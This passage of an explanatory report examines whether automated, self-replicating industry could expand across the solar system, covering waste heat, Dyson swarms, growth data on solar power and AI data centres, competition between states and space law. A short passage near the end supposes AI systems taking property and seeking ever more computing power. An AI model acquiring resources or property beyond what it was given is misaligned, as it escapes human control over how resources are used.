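Doing more of the processing in orbit would help. thequantummilkman also suggests throwing material only a few hundred metres up, where a passing satellite could catch it and carry away most of the heat from the collision. Nobody has worked out whether the satellite would survive. Without a method like these, dismantling Mercury at temperatures ordinary equipment can bear would take thousands of years rather than three decades.

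### How much material a swarm needs

Building the solar collectors could leave most of Mercury intact. Armstrong and Sandberg got their figure of 3.9 kilograms per square metre by dividing half the planet's mass by the area of a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, not by working out what a mirror has to withstand. They expected the real collectors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held by struts. Iron that thin weighs only 8 grams per square metre.

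The last column below shows how heavy the collectors could be if builders used half of each body's mass to make a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun.

| Source | Mass, in billion billion tonnes | Energy to lift a kilogram off the surface | Local sunlight, watts per square metre | Collector weight, per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 330 | 9.0 MJ | 9,100 | 3.9 kg |
| The Moon | 73 | 2.8 MJ | 1,360 | 870 g |
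| All asteroids in the main belt | 2.4 | 0.13 MJ or less | about 180 | 28 g |
| Ceres, the largest of them | 0.94 | 0.13 MJ | 180 | 11 g |

Panels as light as Binder's 100-gram film would need 6% of the Moon's mass, or nearly twice the mass of the asteroid belt. The *Dyson Sphere FAQ* describes an even lighter "Dyson bubble", whose sails are held up by the pressure of sunlight rather than by orbiting. It might need only as much material as a large asteroid, but a perfectly reflecting sail would have to weigh less than about 1.5 grams per square metre, including everything attached to it.

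MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim of a billionfold increase in energy supply requires far less than a complete swarm, since it assumes that collectors catch a thousandth of the Sun's light. Even at 3.9 kilograms per square metre, those collectors would take about 7% of the asteroid belt's mass or 0.2% of the Moon's. Mercury could also supply the material. If lifting it produced as much waste heat as the energy used to lift it, Mercury's surface could radiate that heat at 1,000 K in about 22 years. Heat is therefore a strong objection to building a complete swarm from Mercury within decades, but a weak objection to a billionfold increase in energy supply.

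thequantummilkman proposes asteroids as an alternative because they have weak gravity and their separate surfaces can radiate heat more easily. The drawback is sunlight about fifty times weaker than at Mercury, while refining the material still takes as much energy. If builders used Armstrong and Sandberg's heavy collectors at Ceres, with the same five-year delay, the swarm would double about every 18 months instead of every eight. Lighter collectors would narrow the gap. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* mentions an unpublished version of the Mercury model that tries asteroids and swarms closer to the Sun. Its author thinks that people are unlikely to take Mercury apart.

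### Vacuum, dust and distance

Factories in space would have to radiate away all their heat because they couldn't use surrounding air or water for cooling, as factories on Earth can. A flat, two-sided radiator at room temperature gives off about 900 watts per square metre, so each gigawatt of power that industry uses would need 1.1 square kilometres of radiator. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, solar collectors with one-third efficiency would need about 2.2 square kilometres to supply that gigawatt. Radiators would add substantially to the size of every factory. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but chips and many other machines cannot run hot.

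Sending power between collectors and factories is also harder over long distances, because beams spread. A microwave beam with a 12-centimetre wavelength, sent from a transmitter one kilometre wide, would be over 10,000 kilometres wide after crossing Mercury's orbit, or about twice the width of the planet. Much larger transmitters or lasers could produce a narrower beam, but nobody has sent industrial amounts of power across even a small part of that distance.

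Lunar dust is sharp and clings to surfaces, which is a problem for bearings and an even bigger one for chipmaking. Metzger and colleagues set aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment to build dust-free laboratories before chip production could begin. NASA teams have tested excavators and oxygen plants on Earth, including on a Hawaiian volcano. Those tests show that individual steps can work, but not that a whole industry could run for years in vacuum with only robots to repair it.

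Travel time slows growth as construction delays do. An economical flight from Earth to Ceres takes about 1.3 years. If an industry that would otherwise double every year had to send each new machine on that trip before it could start work, it would double every 20 months. An industry growing around one large asteroid would mostly avoid this delay, and Ceres alone holds about two-fifths of the asteroid belt's mass.

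Metzger and colleagues propose sending 72 tonnes of equipment to the asteroid belt, using about 1,400 tonnes of propellant from the Moon. They assume that energy use in space then triples every year, so that it passes that of the United States in 11 years and reaches a million times that level about 12 years later. Their lunar model does not support this growth rate in the belt, where sunlight is less than a seventh as strong as on the Moon. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* similarly assumes that supply can keep up with demand when estimating the date by which the Sun's whole output would be in use.

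Collisions would take longer to become a problem. Project Dyson (2026) reports a study by Lacki, who expects most unmaintained swarms to break up within a few million years. Arranging the collectors in rings at different distances can extend the time between collisions to tens of thousands of years, much longer than any of these construction schedules.

### What people on Earth would get

The oldest plans for industry in space were meant to serve customers on Earth. The National Space Society describes a crewed factory that would use mostly lunar material to build one 10-gigawatt power satellite a year. The factory would produce about 100,000 tonnes a year. Matching today's world energy use would take 2,000 of these satellites.

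Metzger and colleagues expect robots to make power from space "essentially free". Their claim leaves out the receivers on the ground and the other machines the robots could have built instead. Waste heat would also prevent Earth from using more than a tiny fraction of a billionfold supply.

Goods from space would add heat too. A kilogram that falls to Earth from far away releases at least 63 MJ of heat as it slows down. Importing as much material as the world now uses, about 90 billion tonnes a year, would release nine times as much heat as present energy use. This would warm the planet by only about 0.1 K, so people could import as much as they now mine, but not thousands of times as much.

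Information is much easier to send to Earth than goods, which is one argument for putting data centres in orbit. Computers near the Sun could do research, design products or run simulations and return only the results. Another early product might be rocket fuel for use in space. Space Settlement Progress' *Lunar-derived propellant fueling a cislunar economy may be competitive with Earth* discusses Metzger's later work on extracting water from the Moon to make this fuel.

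Each of these exports would use at most a tiny part of a billionfold energy supply, so most of the output would have to go to more machines and computers, or to people who had moved into space. Freitas and Zachary expected their lunar factory to stop growing once it could meet demand, switch to making products, and grow again only if demand rose. If owners on Earth were the only customers, growth might stop long before any physical limit. Owners might still expand to keep resources from rivals, and MacAskill and Moorhouse list races for resources in space among the challenges that governments should prepare for.

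### From calculation to hardware

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means looking for designs that obey known physics and that future engineers could plausibly build. They acknowledge that checking the physics is much easier than predicting whether or when anyone could build the design. But even checking the physics can go wrong, as it did with their Mercury plan, which has enough energy and material but ignores how fast a planet can radiate heat.

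The NASA group considered only technology that seemed achievable with twenty years of dedicated research. More than forty years later, nobody has built such a factory. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because no government paid for the research, and Metzger and colleagues argue that ordinary industry has since developed much of the technology anyway. But it suggests that a detailed design is a poor guide to when the hardware will exist.

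Calculations are good for ruling out plans, and they can show that sunlight and raw material would not prevent a billionfold expansion. They are much less useful for testing closure, a factory's ability to make all of its own parts, because a designer may not notice a missing part until someone tries to build the factory. The NASA group proposed developing its factory through a series of demonstrations. In an early one, robots in a desert on Earth could try to build a working copy of their own factory, including its chips, using local rock and sunlight.

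## What current construction shows

Energy use and the number of robots are not yet rising steeply, as they would be if machines were already building more machines without human labour. World energy demand grew by 1.3% in 2025 according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), and by 1.7% according to the Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026). The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted 4.66 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. AI hardware is growing much faster.

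The table compares recent growth rates with the yearly doubling, or 100% growth, that Binder estimates for a fully automated economy. The figures for electricity and data centres come from the IEA, those for solar power and batteries from the Energy Institute, and those for chips and the largest data centre from Epoch AI.

| What is growing | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World energy use, 2025 | 1.3 to 1.7% | 41 to 54 years |
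| World electricity use, 2025 | 3% | 23 years |
| Industrial robots at work, 2024 | 9% | 8 years |
| Electricity used by all data centres, 2025 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Solar generation, 2025 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 50% | 20 months |
| Battery capacity, 2025 | 66% | 16 months |
| A fully automated economy (Binder) | 100% | 12 months |
| Power of the largest AI data centre, since mid-2024 | 130% | 10 months |
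| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 150% | 9 months |

Robots matter most to the forecasts, but they are among the slower-growing categories. Factories have installed a little over half a million industrial robots a year since 2021, and that rate has hardly risen, so the total is not compounding. Humanoid robots are starting from a very small base. Omdia, a market research firm, counted about 13,000 shipped in 2025, while Davidson and Hadshar's calculation begins with 100,000.

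### Solar power slows down

Among large physical industries, solar power has come closest to the speeds that Binder calculates. The world installed about 698 gigawatts of panels in 2025 and had nearly 3 terawatts by the end of the year, according to IEA PVPS's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Panels produce their rated power only in full sun. Generation rose by 600 terawatt-hours, or 30%, to an average of about 0.3 terawatts over day and night, which is 1.5% of world energy use. If it kept growing by 30% a year, it would double six more times in 16 years and reach about 20 terawatts, roughly the world's current energy use.

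Growth is already slowing, however. Yearly installations rose by 93% in 2023, 28% in 2024 and 16% in 2025, according to pv magazine, and they will probably fall in 2026. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects 547 gigawatts of new solar power that year, 14% below its count for 2025. This would be the first fall in over a decade. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects 556 gigawatts, down from the 649 it forecast in August. Installations should grow again from 2027, but more slowly than before. The IEA forecasts 3.6 terawatts of additions between 2026 and 2031, according to Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*. On that path, total capacity would next double around the end of 2030, after about five years.

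China is the main cause of the decline. Changes to its power system in 2025 forced solar and wind producers to sell their electricity on the open market at much lower prices, and BloombergNEF expects the country to install 37% less this year. In several other large markets, more solar plants have to switch off for part of the day to avoid overloading the grid.

Neither problem is a shortage of sunlight or materials. Panels produce most of their electricity around midday, so each additional panel earns less unless someone can store the power. This fits Binder's finding that batteries cause most of the slowdown in a solar economy, and gives some support to Hammond's objection that investment stops when customers run out. An automated economy could use the electricity to build more of itself, which would solve the lack of customers but not the need for storage.

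### More computing, less extra power

Sales of AI computing power have doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Part of this growth comes from better chips, which take little or no extra material. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips than in the previous quarter, but the computing power of those shipments doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

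Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the record power capacity doubles every ten months. Together these rates imply that computing per watt improves by a little over 40% a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate for AI hardware. Power is the better comparison for an industrial explosion because it measures how much physical equipment industry has to build and supply.

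The largest AI data center now has about the same power capacity as a large power station. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. Colossus 2, which led in September, has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene has 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle may not be the largest.

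The largest site now planned, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the record for the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3,600 megawatts by then. Epoch AI lists only projects on which construction has started, so a larger site could still appear. Builders can work quickly. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), which is about the speed Binder expects of robot crews.

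### AI's share of the world's energy

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load. That is 0.15% of the 20 terawatts the world uses. It multiplied each chip's maximum power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes this overhead as roughly a factor of two, which would give 24 gigawatts. It also notes that chips may take time to go into service after delivery.

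Actual consumption is lower, at 155 terawatt-hours for AI-focused data centres in 2025, according to IEA figures in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). That is an average of 18 gigawatts, or 0.09% of world energy use. Estimates for all data centres vary more, from the IEA's 485 terawatt-hours to the Energy Institute's 788, partly because the higher figure includes cryptocurrency mining. Both series have grown by 12 to 14% a year since 2020, a little below the 15% that Nachtrieb and Smith applied to world energy use.

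AI is small enough to double by taking a little more from the rest of the economy. It uses 30 gigawatts, so doubling it takes another 30, while world energy use grows by about 260 gigawatts a year. If AI doubled every year, its fourth doubling would need 240 gigawatts, almost all of that growth. Energy supply would then have to grow faster, or other users would have to make do with less. The speed at which data centres double today is therefore very weak evidence of how fast mines, steelworks and power stations could double together.

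Slow growth in the wider economy is equally weak evidence against Binder's forecast, which applies only once machines can do all the work. Better evidence would come from factories that replaced nearly all their workers. The forecast would gain support if those factories could run longer hours, or if robots could build copies of them much faster. The IEA expects economic growth from AI to raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4% by 2035, but it assumes the growth will be concentrated in knowledge-intensive services, mostly in rich countries, whereas an industrial explosion would be concentrated in heavy industry.

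### Shortages and borrowed money

AI companies are already ordering some equipment faster than suppliers can make it. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and demand from data centres will also put pressure on makers of transformers and power electronics.

Connections to the grid are slow as well, so some American developers plan to burn gas on site. To supply a data centre reliably, they need 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand. Only about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. The IEA thinks these bottlenecks have made the fastest near-term forecasts less likely. It expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, doubling about every three years.

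Ostrovsky is more optimistic about power, at least in the United States. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can usually pay for more power. He also cites a calculation that the grid could free 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%. If present trends continue, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, compared with the average of 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used in 2025.

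One would expect shortages like these when demand suddenly shifts towards equipment whose makers had planned for slow growth. They also match the slow first doubling in Binder's model of the transition. Suppliers can eventually expand, so the shortages are better evidence of delay than of a permanent limit.

Companies building data centres may run short of money before they run short of equipment. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects them to invest 75% more in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that capital spending by five of them would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Unlike Binder's automated sector, the data-centre industry as a whole cannot yet pay for its own growth, so companies will need large sums from outside investors. Construction could slow if those investors lose confidence.

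The effect on the American economy is still small. The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He expects the construction to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, but most of the money is spent on imports, which add nothing to American GDP. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The imports also show that the United States is far from making all of its own machines, so any assessment of whether AI hardware can reproduce itself would have to include the foreign factories that make the chips and electrical equipment.

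### Local opposition

American voters voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them on 3 November 2026, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

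The evidence that data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. Ostrovsky notes that between 2020 and 2025, electricity prices in the states with the most data centres often rose less than the national average. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. The complaint about air pollution has clearer support in Memphis, where nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply near the gas turbines that power Colossus 1.

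Data centres use only 1.5% of the world's electricity, but Our World in Data reports that their share is 5% in the United States and over a quarter in Virginia. Local votes against data centres show that resistance can begin very early, when AI's energy use would still have to double more than nine times to match the whole world's current use. These votes do not amount to a national limit, because a developer who loses one can often build in another town.

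### Data centres in orbit

Data centres in space would need no grid connection and have no neighbours. In November 2025 Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip that uses about 700 watts. In May 2025 the Chinese company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 of a planned 2,800 satellites. Together those 12 have roughly the computing power of two or three H100s.

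The larger projects began as filings and announcements. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027.

Supporters of orbital data centres say that a solar panel in a suitable orbit is almost always in sunlight and can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. Critics reply that cooling is harder in a vacuum. Starcloud's 2024 white paper, *Why we should train AI in space*, calculates that a square metre of radiator at 20°C could shed about 630 watts, after allowing for heat from the Sun and the Earth. At that rate, a data centre using as much power as the one at New Carlisle would need 1.6 square kilometres of radiator, about half the area of its solar panels. Cooling is therefore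 possible, but the radiators add weight, and the cost of getting them into orbit depends on launch prices.

Google's *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) suggests that launch prices could fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s. Launching the satellites would then cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt of power, within the $570 to $3,000 that American data centres pay for electricity. At $1,500 a kilogram, close to the list price of a fully loaded Falcon Heavy rocket, launch would cost about $6,100 a year per kilowatt. Neither figure includes the cost of building the satellites.

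Cheaper energy would also save only a small part of a data center's cost. Starcloud estimates that a 40-megawatt cluster would use $140 million of electricity over ten years on the ground, compared with $7 million for solar panels and launch in space. At Binder's price of $425,000 for an eight-chip server, which draws about 14 kilowatts, the cluster's servers would cost about $1.2 billion. Free electricity would therefore cut the combined cost of servers and electricity by only about a tenth. Technicians also could not easily replace chips that failed in orbit. Avoiding grid queues and local opposition may be worth more to developers than the energy savings.

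SpaceX suggested in February 2026 that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year could add 100 gigawatts of computing annually. That is over three times the power needed to run all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but only 0.5% of world energy use. By the company's count, rockets carried about 3,000 tonnes into orbit in 2025, so the tonnage launched each year would have to grow more than 300-fold. A lunar industry that could copy itself would avoid most of those launches, but it would first need a way to make chips.

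## Whether people and states would choose to expand that far

A billionfold increase in the energy supply, shared among today's 8 billion people, would give each person 2.5 terawatts, an eighth of what the whole world uses now. It is hard to say what one person would do with that much power. Owners build factories because they expect to gain from the output, so anyone who forecasts that industry will fill the solar system has to explain who would gain and why nobody would stop them.

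### How much people would want

Rich people may not want many more physical goods. Binder expects them to keep preferring human babysitters and singers, whose services will become expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call cost disease. He correctly notes that this doesn't limit what industry could make. But if households spend most of their income on these services, steelmakers have little reason to expand.

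His better reply is that most people are far from having enough. Bringing the whole world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings, about a quarter of the 13 needed to use all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

Demand for luxuries could expand industry further. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine thousands of AI and robot assistants for each person. A thousand robots per person, each drawing a kilowatt, would use 8,000 terawatts, or 400 times present energy use. Consumer demand could therefore plausibly push industry to Earth's heat limit. But 8,000 terawatts is one part in 48 billion of the Sun's output, so the desire for personal comfort is a poor explanation for why people would build a Dyson swarm.

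### How consumption slows growth

In the formula g = sA − d, consumption slows growth by reducing s, the share of output that people invest. The table uses the earlier example, in which A is 1.5 and 6% of capital wears out each year. It starts with an automated economy that produces as much as today's. The last column shows when yearly consumption would reach ten times today's total output.

| Share of output invested | Growth per year | Doubling time | Years until consumption is ten times today's output |
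|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 129% | 6 months | 3.6 |
| 75% | 107% | 8 months | 3.5 |
| 50% | 69% | 12 months | 4.3 |
| 30% | 39% | 21 months | 6.8 |
| 20% | 24% | 2.9 years | 10.5 |
| 10% | 9% | 7.7 years | 27 |
| 4% | 0 | Never | Never |

People now invest about a fifth of output, and even at that rate the automated economy would double every three years. Investing 90% instead of 75% would speed up growth but slightly delay the tenfold rise in consumption, because people would receive little of the output at first. The real times would be longer, since the table leaves out construction delays and the slow start from today's mix of industries. Binder thinks everyone could live like a wealthy American within about a decade of full automation.

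How much people choose to save depends partly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number called η. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by η%. In the simplest model of saving, patient people choose a growth rate of

g = (A − d)/η

Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2. At 1.35, people in the example would invest three-quarters of output, and at 2 they would invest about half. Satiation would mean a much higher η. If η rose to 10, growth would fall to 14% a year. The estimates come from people with ordinary incomes, so they are weak evidence about how people would behave with ten or a hundred times as much.

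Even if consumers had all they wanted, growth would continue until owners decided to stop building. If consumption levelled off while owners kept every machine running, the share of output left for investment would rise. Owners who build for paying customers would stop, as Hammond's objection implies, because no one would buy what extra factories made.

### Growth without consumers

Governments might keep building for military reasons. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, and that an automated economy would need very few people to make or use its weapons. A government in that position might want more factories even if its citizens didn't want anything more.

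However, arms races do not always continue until a country runs out of resources. After the Korean War, the United States spent no more than about a tenth of its output on defence for the rest of the Cold War. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Rivals care mostly about their relative strength, so they can stop at any level if each trusts the other to stop too.

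AI systems could also become owners. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether digital beings should have the right to earn wages and hold property. Software can copy itself, and every copy needs computing power, so a population of AI owners might never have enough, whereas a fixed number of humans could. AI ownership is the most direct route to using a large part of the Sun's output, but it would happen only if people gave AI systems property or the systems took it.

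### The competition argument

Binder argues that bans on automation would fail because it is so profitable. If one American state banned the robots, builders would move to another, just as a developer who loses a local vote on a data centre can try another town. If the United States abstained and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed to a ban, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation would never go away.

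The arithmetic supports him on how much a country would lose by abstaining. After ten doublings, a rival that started at the same size would be about a thousand times larger than the country that abstained. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that growth would favour the countries that took the most risks with safety or ignored environmental rules, and that more careful countries might lower their standards to keep up. They add that authoritarian governments may be able to impose higher saving.

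Binder is less convincing when he says that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson notes that no country can make advanced chips alone, because essential steps take place in different parts of the world. A coalition that controlled some of those steps could hold back a country that broke an agreement, though this would delay the country more than stop it. In one of Davidson's examples, cutting off trade reduces output to a third, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in 19 months.

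A country might also accept being poorer if it still felt safe. Nuclear weapons let a small economy deter a large one, so a country could fall behind without being conquered. That protection would disappear if the richer country built an effective missile defence, a possibility that MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously.

Checking an agreement to limit industry may be easier than the competition argument implies, because large solar farms and orbiting collectors are visible and give off heat. But if industry could double every month, a country that began with 1% of its rivals' capacity would catch up in about seven months, so inspectors and governments would have to act much faster than they usually do.

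### When states have held back

Antarctica is the clearest case of states choosing not to exploit a commons. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and set aside the territorial claims that seven of them had made. In 1988 the treaty's members agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining under certain rules, but Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the members banned mining instead. The ban has no expiry date, although any member with a vote can ask for a review from 2048. The ban has cost very little so far, because nobody has found a deposit worth mining there.

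Governments restrained a profitable technology when they agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Chemical companies could make substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so countries had more to lose by refusing to join than by giving up the chemicals.

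Restraint can also last when some participants defect. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling. Norway objected and still hunts whales, Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same. Most countries have still kept to the suspension, and a few whaling fleets give their owners no power over anyone else.

Full automation would be much harder to restrain than any of these, because it would bring enormous profits and military power and has no obvious substitute. The closest precedent is nuclear weapons. Dozens of countries could probably build them, but only nine have them, and South Africa dismantled the six it had made. Many of the others rely on an ally's protection, while the strongest countries have kept their arsenals. This suggests that most countries might accept limits on automated industry if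 the leading powers protected them, but it gives much less reason to expect the leading powers to limit themselves.

These precedents give more reason to hope for restraint in space than on Earth. Binder's argument is mainly about whether automation begins. Countries that had already automated could still agree to leave most of the solar system alone, as long as none of them feared that another would claim it first.

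### Claiming the solar system

To explain why states might fear being outgrown, Davidson first asks whether one country could outgrow all the others without taking anything from them. If growth accelerates as an economy gets larger, the largest economy keeps pulling further ahead. But countries that trade with each other grow as a single bloc, so the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest combined. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

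He considers copying the strongest objection. Followers can adopt inventions without repeating the research, and competing American AI companies would want to sell their services to factories abroad, where most of the world's machines are. Blocking those sales would take a large, coordinated effort. Even if the leader reached 90% of world output, others could catch up once the leader ran out of new technology to discover.

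Resources in space could make such a temporary lead permanent. If the leader claimed 90% of the solar system while it had 90% of world output, followers could later copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy and materials. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which had better weapons than many of its neighbours and expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. Russia still draws much of its power from that land.

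Davidson asks whether a country with 60% of world output could also increase its share this way, to more than 90% of the resources, but leaves the question open. If every country expanded at the same rate from the same date, the shares would stay at 60% and 40%. But each doubling that the leading country completed before the others began would double its size relative to theirs, so a head start of about 2.6 doublings would raise its share from 60% to 90%. In an economy that doubled every year, that would take a lead of about two years and seven months.

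Small differences in saving would have the same effect over a long expansion. Going from all the sunlight that reaches the Earth to the Sun's whole output takes about 30 doublings. If the leader invested 55% of its output and everyone else 50%, with the other figures as in the saving table, the leader's share would grow from 60% to 92% over that expansion. If the rates were swapped, the others' share would grow from 40% to 84%.

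These calculations, like Davidson's, assume that nobody interferes. But countries with 40% of the world's output would have strong reasons and considerable means to stop a rival from taking nearly everything. They would have to act early. The leader might promise not to threaten them, and it could first occupy a few especially useful places, such as the almost permanently sunlit peaks near the Moon's poles. A country with 60% of output could plausibly end up with over 90% of the resources, but only if the others failed to respond within the first few doublings.

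### What space law permits

The main legal obstacle is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which every country active in space has joined. Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024) identifies four articles as the most relevant to mining:

- Article I gives all countries free access to space and says that its use should benefit all of them.
- Article II forbids any country to appropriate the Moon or another celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using it or by occupying it.
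- Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do.
- Article IX requires countries to show due regard for each other's activities and to avoid harmful contamination.

No country could therefore lawfully annex Mercury. The treaty does not specify who owns material that a company has mined. The European Society of International Law's *Space Mining in Practice* describes the legality of space mining as highly controversial among states and experts. Supporters compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the ocean. Critics reply that permanently taking a resource is a form of appropriation.

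In 2015, the United States became the first country to pass a law letting its companies own and sell what they extract in space. The law disclaims any American sovereignty over the places where they extract it. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws, and Russia has criticised the approach. Italy enacted a general space law in June 2025, according to Mak's *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements*.

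The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, support the American side of the argument. They state that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation, and they provide for temporary "safety zones" around operations, where others should coordinate to avoid interference. Vietnam became the 78th signatory on 28 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). China and Russia have not signed.

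UN negotiators are drafting principles that would apply more widely. A draft from October 2025 included a clause much like the one in the Accords, in brackets because members had not agreed on it, according to *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), a submission by Space Renaissance International. In September 2026 the group's chair published a consolidated draft that chose between, combined or removed earlier alternatives. Members planned six meetings to discuss it before the responsible UN subcommittee meets in April 2027 (Ünüvar, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, 2026). The principles will not be binding even if everyone accepts them.

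Brookings' *Due Regard and the Evolving Law of Outer Space Operations* predicts that the early rules will come from what states and companies do in space, so practice may settle the matter before negotiators do. *Resource Extraction in Outer Space* compares space mining with the American mining law of 1872, which let prospectors claim minerals they found on public land, and with the right of capture, under which a resource belongs to whoever takes it first. Rules like these would reward an early start, which could turn 60% of output into 90% of resources.

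Nobody wrote the present rules with an industrial explosion in mind. If extraction is lawful, nothing in the treaty clearly limits its scale, so a company might take an asteroid apart and own all the pieces without its government claiming the asteroid. The word "inherently" leaves room to argue that extraction on that scale would be appropriation, but no court has ruled on it. A government can also leave the treaty with one year's notice. Clearer rules could still help. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that other countries would be more willing to stop an exclusive claim, while they still could, if it plainly violated international law.

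### The case for limits

Some economists think economies should aim to produce enough rather than as much as possible. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, by O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), argues from post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries. They write that economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs, and that humanity has already crossed seven of the nine "planetary boundaries" that define a safe level of environmental pressure.

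Their main tool for controlling physical growth is a resource cap, a fixed limit on how much energy or material people may use. For AI, this could mean limiting data centres' energy use or setting "compute budgets". They also suggest taxing environmental damage. They prefer not to rely on efficiency, because a cap works however factory owners respond, while owners of a more efficient factory usually produce more instead of using fewer resources, which is known as the rebound effect.

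The argument for a cap is strongest where the harm depends directly on the total, as with waste heat. Even efficient machines would overheat the planet if people built enough of them, but a cap on heat would prevent that. A cap need not keep anyone poor. If energy use grew tenfold using fusion or fission, waste heat would warm the planet by only about 0.1 K, and output on that scale could be enough for everyone to live like a wealthy American. Materials would be a harder problem. With present methods, ten times today's extraction would be 18 times the sustainable level given in Naudé's source.

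Other parts of the case are weaker. Surveys generally find that, even among the well-off, people with higher incomes report being somewhat happier, though each extra dollar adds less. O'Neill and colleagues also warn that AI trained to pursue endless growth might treat people as resources. That danger is speculative, since developers do not train their models to maximise GDP, although competing owners could use them for something similar. Planetary boundaries apply to the Earth, so they are as much a reason to move heavy industry into space as to limit it.

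A cap in one country, like any other form of restraint, would leave industry free to grow elsewhere. O'Neill and colleagues propose treating AI as a global commons and developing it internationally, which would address this problem if the major powers agreed. They also recommend "collective self-limitation", in which communities decide together how much is enough. Citizens could do this even if they didn't believe growth was harmful, because they might prefer to do other things.

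### Leaving things unused

The moral reasons for restraint go beyond human welfare. Forests, deserts and oceans are home to other living things that don't benefit from solar farms, and many people value wild places for their own sake. Most of the solar system is probably lifeless, so concern for other living things hardly applies there. But asteroids preserve a record of how the planets formed, and careless industry could destroy any native microbes on Mars, whose discovery would matter to science.

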